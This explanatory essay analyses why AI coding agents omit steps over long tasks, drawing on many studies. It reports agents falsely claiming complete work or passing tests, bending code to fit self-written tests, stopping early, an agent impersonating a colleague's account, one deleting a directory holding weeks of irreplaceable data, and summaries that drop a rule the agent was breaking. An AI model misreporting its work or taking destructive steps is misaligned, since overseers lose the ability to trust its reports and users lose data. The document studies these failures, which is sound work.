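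Their main disagreement could come from the length of the conversation, since Mittal tested single replies. In other research, prohibitions have failed over time. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that compliance declined over 50-turn conversations even with only one rule to follow.

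A long conversation also gives the model more of its own writing to imitate. Every reply that begins with "STATUS:" is an example for the next one, but a reply without bullet points contains nothing to remind the model of the rule against them. Once a bullet point has slipped in, the model has an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of distance. If imitation preserved the requirements, the developer can't take much reassurance from the result, because an agent that commits once in three hours has no earlier test runs of its own to copy.

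Prohibitions also differ in how likely the model is to do the forbidden thing without them. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small Qwen model questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the obvious word. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when it would rarely have given that word anyway, and in 44% when the word was by far its most likely answer. The conversations were short, so their length doesn't explain the failures. *StateWise* (2026) reports that replies written without its forbidden-word rules still satisfied them about 94% of the time. Some of the prohibitions in Mittal's study may have held up because the model was unlikely to break them even without being told.

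That can't be true of the rule against commas, which models rarely satisfy by accident. Instructions can also overcome strong habits. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, avoided those words in 34% of its descriptions without being told to, and in 98.5% when it had the list in advance. Bullet points may be an unusually strong habit in incident summaries, but Gamage ran no trials without the rules, so we don't know how often models would use them by default.

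The two studies also differ in how many rules the models had to follow, with eight in Gamage's and one in most of Mittal's prompts. That probably isn't the main difference, because compliance with the ban on commas stayed at 100% in all three models when Mittal combined up to five rules.

Some prohibitions also matter only at a particular moment. A ban on commas applies to every sentence, but "stay out of the billing folder" matters only when tracing a bug leads the agent there. By then the agent may have gone two hours without needing the rule, and it has to remember the rule at the right time, much as it would a postponed task. Many instructions can be phrased as either a requirement or a prohibition. For example, "Ask me before deleting anything" and "Don't delete anything until I approve" call for the same behaviour.

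An experiment could settle the question. One group of agents would get the rule "Run the full test suite before committing" and another "Don't commit until the full test suite has passed". The same behavior would satisfy both rules, so any difference in compliance would come from the wording. The researchers would first measure how often the agent runs the suite with no rule, then vary the length of the session and whether the agent commits once or many times. In some long sessions, they would replace the agent's earlier work with a version that follows every rule. Gamage proposes this change to tell whether failures come from distance from the instruction or from the agent imitating its earlier mistakes. If prohibitions are inherently more fragile, the second wording should fail more often as sessions get longer, even when the earlier work follows every rule. If timing matters most, both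 wordings should fail equally often, and most often when the agent commits only once. If habit matters most, failures should be most common in projects where the agent seldom ran the suite without a rule, whichever wording it received.

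## Steps the agent never included in its picture of the task

An agent can forget only a step that it once had in mind. If the step was never part of its picture of the task, a reminder may not help. Suppose that just before the commit, the developer writes, "Remember the rule about tests." An agent that had forgotten to run the full test suite would probably now run it. But if the agent had mistaken its six passing tests for the full suite, it would answer that it had already followed the rule, and then commit. The developer would have to tell it that those six tests are not the full suite.

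An agent may never consider a step because people take it for granted and don't mention it. The agent may also read an instruction as not covering the case at hand, or count the task as finished in its plan while work remains.

### Expectations that nobody states

People rarely say what they think their listeners already know. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI advice for people in restricted circumstances, traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. A developer who asks for a bug fix, for example, doesn't add that the program should still start afterwards.

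Language models meet many requirements that their prompts leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions, then tested models with prompts that omitted some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7%) and much worse on requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. The three models tested are now old, so these figures have probably changed. The weakness with conditional requirements matters for agents because many steps people expect of them, such as a check before a deletion, depend on the situation.

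*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on such steps in 205 simulated situations, most of them modelled on actions that an iPhone can perform. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't mention backups, but a careful assistant would check that a file has one before deleting it. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the situations. That figure covers only hard cases, because situations that every frontier model handled correctly in trials were discarded. A failure also doesn't show that the agent never thought of the step. It may have thought of the backups and not bothered to check.

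An agent can overlook an unstated restriction because it doesn't need the restriction to finish the task. An unclear goal, by contrast, gives it a reason to stop and ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and versions that left something vague or unsaid. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear restrictions lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those restrictions fell by 73.0 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have let them complete some of the unfinished work, but most of the violations would have remained.

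### Reading an instruction differently

Even when agents are given the same written rules, they can understand the task differently. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents the same rules file, which contained two rules that turned out to conflict. One told them to add idempotency keys (identifiers that prevent a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice). The other told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't mention such keys. Three agents followed the second rule. Codex followed the first, and its score on tests the agents couldn't see fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

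In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed, but they followed its reading of the rules, while the hidden tests followed Dhuri's. Codex added something here rather than leaving anything out, and the 11 steps come from only four small projects. But the same thing can happen when an agent reads an instruction too narrowly, because it writes tests for the task as it understands it, and they pass.

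*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) found this pattern in much larger jobs, where agents spent hours extending software they had written or modified themselves. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages. It passed every public test but got the size of certain elements wrong. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. In another run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two inputs to an email command to match a test it had written, although a specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Agents that passed the same steps had mostly compared their work with something independent, such as the original program or an established test suite.

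### Treating the task as finished

A plan can also end too soon. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent running on qwen3.7-max was given a research task. After about 65 seconds, without having run any experiment, it announced that it had completed the hypothesis stage and was "Ready for your next instruction". The message suggests that the agent expected a separate instruction for each stage, and so did not yet see the experiment as part of its job.

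*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to count such failures in systems where several agents work together. Premature termination accounted for 6.2% of the recorded failures, missing or incomplete verification for 8.2%, and incorrect verification for 9.1%. These are shares of all failures, so they don't measure how often a task ended too early. The models were also much weaker than today's.

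Zeng and colleagues' figures come from nine recent models. Each step had a limit of two to four hours, but only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of it. In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final report called the step complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. An agent that had left part of the task out of its picture would write exactly this report, though so would one that was hiding a known gap. In another 26%, the agent named specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with over an hour left. Those agents had represented the missing work, so their omissions belong elsewhere. (Some agents stop because they believe that they are running out of space, which is a different case again.)

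An agent's report that it finished a step is weak evidence that it did. Of the steps that agents reported as finished without reservation, 57% failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, as 26% of the steps it reported this way failed, compared with 43% of all its steps.

Agents can also carry on for too long. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in successful runs, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the agent had first produced a correct repair. Agents spent most of this time checking and exploring, and some broke the repair with later edits. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) counted 124 runs in which an agent stopped before its time was up, and in 14 of them it had done most of the task but not all. A general tendency to hurry therefore can't explain the omissions. Agents seem to be poor at judging when they are done, since they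 sometimes stop too early and sometimes continue too long.

### What agents check before they report success

Coding agents run tests, usually many times. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined 7,745 records of agents repairing programs and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, with a range of 2 to 19 across combinations of agent and model. In Dhuri's study, Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. An agent that repairs code without running any tests is therefore unusual, and it is more useful to measure which tests an agent runs.

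*Done, But Still Working* (2026) did this for 893 runs of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. It classified the first test run that passed in each, then checked the repair against hidden tests for the bug:

| What the agent tested | Share of runs | Repairs that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that held the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests from the project | 21% | 60% |
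| Only a script the agent had written | 5% | 60% |
| Unclear | 22% | 70% |

Even when the agent tested the right part of the project, 28% of the repairs were wrong. More work seldom fixed this. With one harness, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a test the agent chose had a faulty repair at that point, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

A test run can also be out of date by the time the agent reports it. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes four reports in which an agent wrote that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run.

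In work without tests, agents leave larger gaps. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review file collections small enough to fit in the context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

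The remaining 19.6% admitted leaving files unread, so in those runs the agent's picture of the task included those files. The others are harder to interpret. An agent may have searched the files for keywords and regarded that as a review, or it may have known that it had skipped some. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce the false claims. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked complete, or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported and never had to learn the difference between finishing and saying they had finished. Neither explanation requires the agent to have decided to deceive in that run.

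Similar gaps occur in real projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the record and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. They also classified 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn after a user objected. The largest group, at 32.4%, overstated how complete the work was. For example, an agent asked to add a dropdown menu changed one form and announced, "All changes are in place". The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes, and the agent may never have known those controls existed.

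### Why a missing step is hard to notice

An agent could catch such gaps by reviewing its work at the end, but language models have had particular trouble noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program can do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code changes from GitHub. When the task was to find inserted lines instead of deleted ones, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

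Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spotting missing lines to how attention works. The weight a model gives an earlier token depends on how well a "query" computed from the current token matches a "key" computed from the earlier one. A deleted line has no tokens and therefore no keys, which leaves the model nothing to attend to at the gap. When the researchers put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%, and the other two models they tried also improved. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty.

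These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do far better on text. With images, the problem has lasted into 2026. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used photographs of objects with an essential part edited out, such as a wheelchair without its front wheels. Nine current models recognised the omission only 40% to 70% of the time.

A coding agent that reviews its work before a commit has a harder task in one respect than Fu and colleagues' models. The models had the complete original next to the damaged copy, whereas the agent has its edits and test results but no full list of what it should have done. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns AI systems that check clinical notes, reports that an automated search for better instructions produced ones that tell the checker to list the expected items. The checker can then look for each item instead of having to notice a gap.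 For a coding agent, a list with an unticked entry for the full test suite would serve the same purpose as Fu and colleagues' marker. But if the agent writes the list itself, it can include only the steps it has thought of.

### Omission or misreading

Suppose the developer had written only "Run the tests before committing". The agent runs the one test that reproduces the bug, sees it pass, considers the instruction satisfied and commits. It may seem to have followed the instruction as it understood it and omitted nothing.

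Whether an agent omitted a step depends on what the relevant norm required and what the agent was able to do, not on what it believed. If the agent sincerely misread the task, the omission may be unwitting, but it is still an omission.

The norm depends partly on the instruction's purpose. Developers run tests before a commit largely to find out whether a repair has broken something else, which the test for the bug doesn't check. If the project's contributor guide also gives a single command for running all the tests, then "the tests" means the full suite, and the agent's failure to run it is an omission. Other teams run only the relevant tests on their own machines and leave the full suite to a server that checks every change later. An agent on such a team has read the instruction as a colleague would, so there is no omission, even if the developer meant something else. The rule in the original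 example used the words "the full test suite", which rule out the narrow reading.

Sometimes both readings are reasonable and nothing in the project shows which one was meant, so the full run wasn't specifically required. The agent may still have omitted a much easier step, saying that it had run only one test. A developer who reads "all tests pass" can't tell which tests were run, but one who reads "the test for the date bug passes; I didn't run the rest" can correct the misunderstanding in a minute.

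The ability condition excludes fewer cases than it might seem to. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried eight times to run a group of tests with the wrong command before it found the project's test script. All 31 tests then passed. If the agent had given up after the eighth attempt, it would still have been able to run the tests, because the script was already in the project.

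### When the agent should supply the step

Sometimes the fault lies with the person who gave the instruction. A developer who wanted the full suite, for instance, could have asked for it. Huang and colleagues scored agents against restrictions that some versions of a task never mentioned, and an agent that breaks a rule it had no way to discover has done nothing wrong. Dhuri, likewise, hadn't intended the two rules to conflict.

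But developers can't avoid the problem by writing everything down. In the study of unstated requirements, performance on the stated ones dropped by as much as 19% as prompts included more of them. Developers also can't easily tell which requirements need stating. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when the prompt left them out, but which ones a model meets unprompted can change with an update. From one model version to the next, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. An agent that has always run the full test suite unprompted could therefore stop doing so after an update, even if the developer's prompt stays the same.

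*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard for when an agent may act on an assumption in a user's request. In its example, a user asks an agent to cancel a reservation under a certain name, which implies that there is only one, but the search finds two. The agent may cancel once it has seen evidence that only one reservation fits, once the user has said which one they mean, or, if the cancellation can be undone, once it has told the user that it is unsure.

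A developer who says "run the tests" similarly assumes that the agent has the same tests in mind. An agent that has run one test and can see two hundred test files has reason to doubt this. It can check the contributor guide, ask, or commit locally and report exactly what it ran. Reporting afterwards is not enough if the commit will immediately release the software to customers.

The same reasoning extends to steps that nobody mentioned. A competent agent should check for backups before it deletes a user's files, because the check takes a moment, the loss may be permanent, and almost anyone would want it to check. The agent can't be expected to know that one customer still uses a ten-year-old version of the software and that the developer wants every fix tested on it. But if a settings file in the project lists that version as supported, the agent had a clue, and failing to follow it up is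 an omission.

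## How small lapses add up over a long task

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still make a mistake in most long tasks. Suppose it completes each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it finishes *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99% and the task has 100 steps, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Suppose the agent checks every step, catches 90% of its errors and repairs every error it catches. The chance that a step leaves an error behind then falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the agent skips 30% of the checks, it catches only 63% of its errors (0.7 × 0.9), and that chance rises to 0.37%.

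| Checking | Chance that a step leaves an error | Chance of no remaining errors after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Every step | 0.1% | 90% |
| 30% of checks skipped | 0.37% | 69% |

In this example, skipping one check does less harm than skipping one ordinary step. A skipped step is itself an error, and it has a 10% chance of getting past its check. A skipped check lets an error through only if the step was wrong and the check would have caught it, which has a probability of 0.9%. But many checks cover a lot of work at once. With these numbers, skipping a check does more harm than skipping a step once the check covers more than 11 steps. The full test suite covers everything the developer's agent did in three hours.

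*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) extends the formula to checks that make mistakes of their own. A check improves reliability only if:

(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*

Here *c* is the chance that the check flags a real error, *r* the chance that the agent then repairs it, *f* the chance that the check flags a correct step, and *b* the chance that the needless correction breaks something. With *p* at 99%, *c* at 90% and *r* at 100%, the check does more harm than good if it flags 5% of correct steps and a fifth of the resulting corrections break something. This may happen when the agent checks its work only by rereading it. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models that correct their reasoning without any outside signal don't reliably improve it and can make it worse.

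### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula also assumes that an error at one step doesn't make the next error more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

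The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, so an early mistake didn't make later turns count as wrong. To test whether the growing context or the model's own errors caused the decline, they wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the history was error-free, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The largest models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still did worse after an incorrect one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

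Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning traces didn't refer to those answers. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier work this way because it has to build on it.

Later studies found related effects in other tasks. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen model number the records in a ledger without reasoning first. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong value. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

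*The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 90.9% of maths problems when its tool calls ran without errors and 61.5% when at least one failed. Harder problems probably cause more tool errors and more wrong answers, but the study's controlled interventions show that errors left in the history can affect what a model does next.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of labelled runs, with 2,518 by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. In software engineering, steps were wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from imitation, from building on faulty work or from the difficulty of the task.

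This clustering makes an average error rate misleading. At those rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If the errors were independent, a run of 28 steps (the average length in software engineering) would be error-free about 25% of the time. With clustering, the figure is about 43%, because the risk at each step stays at 3% until the first error. Runs that do contain errors have more of them, on average, than they would if errors were independent.

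A record of past failures can also help. *LEAF* (2026) tested agents that control robots. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 45% at first, 62% when it could retry without memory of earlier attempts, and 86% when it kept the history of its failures. Claude Opus 5.5's rates were 44%, 58% and 79%. The main difference from the running totals may be that these agents knew their earlier attempts had failed, whereas the wrong answers in the artificial histories weren't marked as wrong. An agent that skips its tests also has unmarked errors in its history.

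### Early assumptions

A model can also go wrong at the start by filling a gap in its instructions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. One conversation begins with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user says only later how many snowballs Jay can make in an hour and how many melt.

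Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the full instruction at once. With the same pieces in a single message, performance was 95.1% of the original level, so the rewording can't explain the drop. The models often proposed a full answer too early, made assumptions about the missing details, and then relied on that answer when the details arrived. Their best runs were only 16% worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

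Repeating all the pieces at the end helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces came one at a time, 76.6 when a recap followed, and 90.9 when they all came in a single message with no conversation before it. The model had every fact in front of it with both the recap and the single message, so its earlier answers probably account for most of the remaining gap.

Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec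 (2026) trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, so the problem isn't a fixed limit of the technology.

A coding agent that mistakes six tests for the full suite early on could likewise keep making that mistake after it opens a contributor guide that lists many more.

### How one omission leads to others

When a test fails, an error message is added to the context, and the agent usually deals with it next. If the agent never runs the test, no message appears, and nothing later in the context prompts a correction.

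Suppose the developer's agent commits its untested repair and writes "date bug fixed" in its notes. It then uses the repaired function in the code that sends payment reminders, deletes an old workaround that now seems unnecessary, and closes the bug report. Each step is reasonable if the repair works. The agent has no reason to test the reminders for date errors, because it has recorded the bug as fixed. A compaction can drop rules, and it can also make this problem worse by shortening "fixed but untested" to "fixed".

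In a real session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock version of the program it was meant for. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", although it had never tried the plugin with the real program's services. Anyone relying on that report, including the agent itself, would have had little reason to run the real test.

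*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses. Among the errors specific to long tasks, the most common kind was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from earlier. Forgetting information was less common. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct on its own, and that the share of mistakes that were new rather than consequences of earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

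Evidence of an error often appears before a run fails, but agents may not act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a link. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

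### Why agents can still finish long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. Yet agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which seems to contradict this calculation.

Models can complete longer tasks partly because they make fewer errors. Under the formula's assumptions, the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. This gives 69 steps when *p* is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this result to argue that progress on short tests can look slow while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly.

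The other part is that an agent can make several errors and still succeed if it repairs them, while the formula gives only the chance of making none. In Rahman and colleagues' software engineering runs, agents that made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time.

Figures on task length alone can't show how much recovery contributes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute that a task would take a human. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study whose data Ord used, found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, which could be a sign of recovery. But *Within-task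 hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same decline, because the agent fails the hard tasks early and the ones it is still working on later are mostly easy.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiplying a model's success rates on separate subtasks predicts how often it completes the whole workflow. For workflows of 20 subtasks, this method predicted 41.4%, but models completed 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which allowed a workflow to pass even if some subtasks were wrong. The researchers also think that a model that can handle the early parts of a workflow can usually handle the later ones. Both explanations could hold even if the models corrected none of their mistakes.

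### What recovery depends on

Feedback from the environment matters more to an agent's recovery from mistakes than its own insight. In software engineering, agents' reasoning overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages often revealed it. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed that something was wrong, yet solved only 19% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since the terminal tasks seldom confirmed whether a fix had worked. With no visible error, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven. A coding agent that skips its tests therefore loses much of the feedback it needs to complete long tasks.

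An agent also has to work out what went wrong. Hu, Li and colleagues restarted computer-using agents partway through their own failed runs (*Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, 2026). GPT 5.5 noticed an error in 38% of attempts and recovered in 22%, while Claude Opus 4.8 noticed one in 33% and recovered in 24%. These rates probably understate how well the models recover in general, because the test used only failures they hadn't avoided or repaired the first time. GPT 5.5 had completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start.

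Hu and colleagues found that telling models only that an earlier error existed helped much less than also naming the step, the application and the type of error. In *SecondChance* (2026), telling 12 models where an error was barely changed how often they corrected it, but giving them a repair plan helped substantially. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues' hint included the type of error. The robot tests in *LEAF* support this explanation, because the strongest models could usually carry out a repair once they knew the hidden cause.

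Agents become less likely to recover from an error over time if the evidence of it disappears. Hu and colleagues let the agents see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When the agents took over 25 steps after the original error, none of the six models recovered in any run. In 67% of attempts that involved several applications, the agents never went back to the application where the error began, and they often corrected only what was on the screen.

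Removing a mistake from an agent's context can leave it in the project, a problem described in the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). If a harness deletes the record of a bad edit so the agent won't imitate it, the edit is still in the code, but the agent no longer has a record of it. Partial repairs may not be enough either. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, about the same as when they recovered from none (20.6%).

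Some errors can't be repaired. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished the build, and the benchmark scored the task as solved.

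## Cases between a lapse and a decision

Under the working criterion, an omission is intentional if the agent represented the step and left it out for a reason of its own. Some omissions meet only part of this criterion. An agent may skip a step on purpose because it is mistaken about its own situation, or drop a rule it is already breaking. It may follow a habit it never chose, or leave a check to a colleague who leaves it to someone else.

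### Running out of room

In September 2025, the software company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached the limit of its context window, it began summarising its work and making quicker decisions. According to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), Cognition's researchers saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it believed it was running out of space, even if it had plenty left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

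Cognition fixed this by switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens, which gave the model no extra room. The limit now appeared far away, and the model went back to working normally. The shortcuts therefore depended on the model's estimate of its available space.

Suppose Devin had written, "I'm almost out of context, so I'll commit now and skip the full suite." It would have represented the test run and left it out to finish in time, which makes this a declined step by the criterion, even though the belief behind it was false. Someone who leaves a dinner early to catch the last train leaves on purpose, even if the train actually runs an hour later. The agent that mistook its commit for an interim save was wrong about what the instruction covered, whereas Devin was wrong about its resources and could have known exactly what it was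 skipping.

But some of the shortcuts may have been unintentional. A model that is hurrying may go straight from the repair to the commit without thinking of the tests. A larger nominal window would prevent that omission too, by removing the reason to hurry. Cognition's remedy is therefore good evidence that the model's estimate of its remaining space caused the shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the model had thought of each step it skipped.

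Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for the same behaviour in six models using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. Every puzzle fitted within the models' limits. When a model failed, a panel of other models judged whether it had given up on the grounds that the task was too long, or had tried and got it wrong. Giving up accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's.

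When models expressed this worry, they overestimated the tokens their answers required by about 24%, whereas they otherwise underestimated by 19%. This fits Cognition's account, but the researchers asked for the estimates only after the models had finished, so some estimates may have been justifications for giving up. Models also wasted tokens when they expressed the worry, as correct answers that contained it were 54% longer than those that didn't.

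Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a small OpenAI model on correct solutions that showed no such worry. The detected rate of worry fell from 28% to 12% on five-disk puzzles and from 63% to 34% on seven-disk puzzles, although the training examples included neither size and the model had no extra space. Giving up early is therefore at least partly a learned tendency that more training can change.

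Anthropic's later models no longer seem to have the particular problem that Cognition found. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Sonnet 4.5 also wrapped up tasks too soon in the company's own harness, but that Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Anthropic explains in another engineering post that compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the harness had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with notes from the old one.

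Some recent models still stop when space really is short. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, NVIDIA researchers Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four models a 64,000-token limit, a warning as they approached it, and a tool for summarising older material to make room. Three mostly summarised and carried on, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly stopped and gave its answer. The warning was accurate, so Opus 5.5 was not mistaken about the space left, but it could have used the tool to make more. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" among the topics in its guide to Claude Haiku 5.5, though an agent can stop early for many reasons besides a supposed lack of space.

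Devoto and colleagues use the term "context anxiety" more broadly, to include summarising too early. Without an instruction to wait until 85% of the limit, Opus 5.5 typically made its first summary after using 16% of a 128,000-token budget, and Kimi K3 after using 29%. An agent that summarises early hasn't skipped any work, but each unnecessary summary may lose an instruction.

A reminder about the tests may do little for an agent that cuts work short because it believes it has no room left in its context. The agent may already know the rule, but it needs to know how much space it has. Anthropic suggests a prompt explaining that the harness will compact the context automatically, so the agent shouldn't stop early to save tokens.

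### A rule the agent is already breaking

In the program-rebuilding tasks, an agent might download the original program's source code, later fill its context window, and then write a summary that doesn't mention the ban on using the internet. The summary prompt asked for constraints, so leaving out the ban is itself an omission.

Salle and colleagues conjecture that an agent that has already broken a rule has little incentive to restate it, but their counts support this for only one model. Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke a rule before its first compaction, and when it did, it typically did so within about the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400. Only one of GPT-5.4's 11 rule-breaking runs and none of GPT-5.3-Codex's ten began breaking rules that early. The GPT models' summaries also dropped far more rules than Opus 4.6's, usually before the agent had broken any, so a wish to avoid an inconvenient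 rule can't explain most of those losses. A better test would compare a model's summaries from runs in which it had already broken a rule with its summaries from runs in which it hadn't.

Even when the violation came first, the omission could have happened in several ways. The model may have dropped the rule, as it drops others, because it could continue the work without it. The summary may also have followed the record, which by then described building on downloaded code, so a ban on downloading did not fit. Or the model may have recognised that the rule would block its work and left it out for that reason. Only in this last case is the omission intentional, because the model's representation of the rule and its goal together explain it.

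A summary that merely follows the record of a model's earlier actions resembles motivated forgetting in people. Someone who keeps breaking a diet may forget the doctor's exact advice. The forgetting is convenient, and their own conduct helped to cause it, but they never decided to forget. Discomfort presumably contributes to this in people, whereas the text describing a model's earlier actions could be enough to produce a similar effect.

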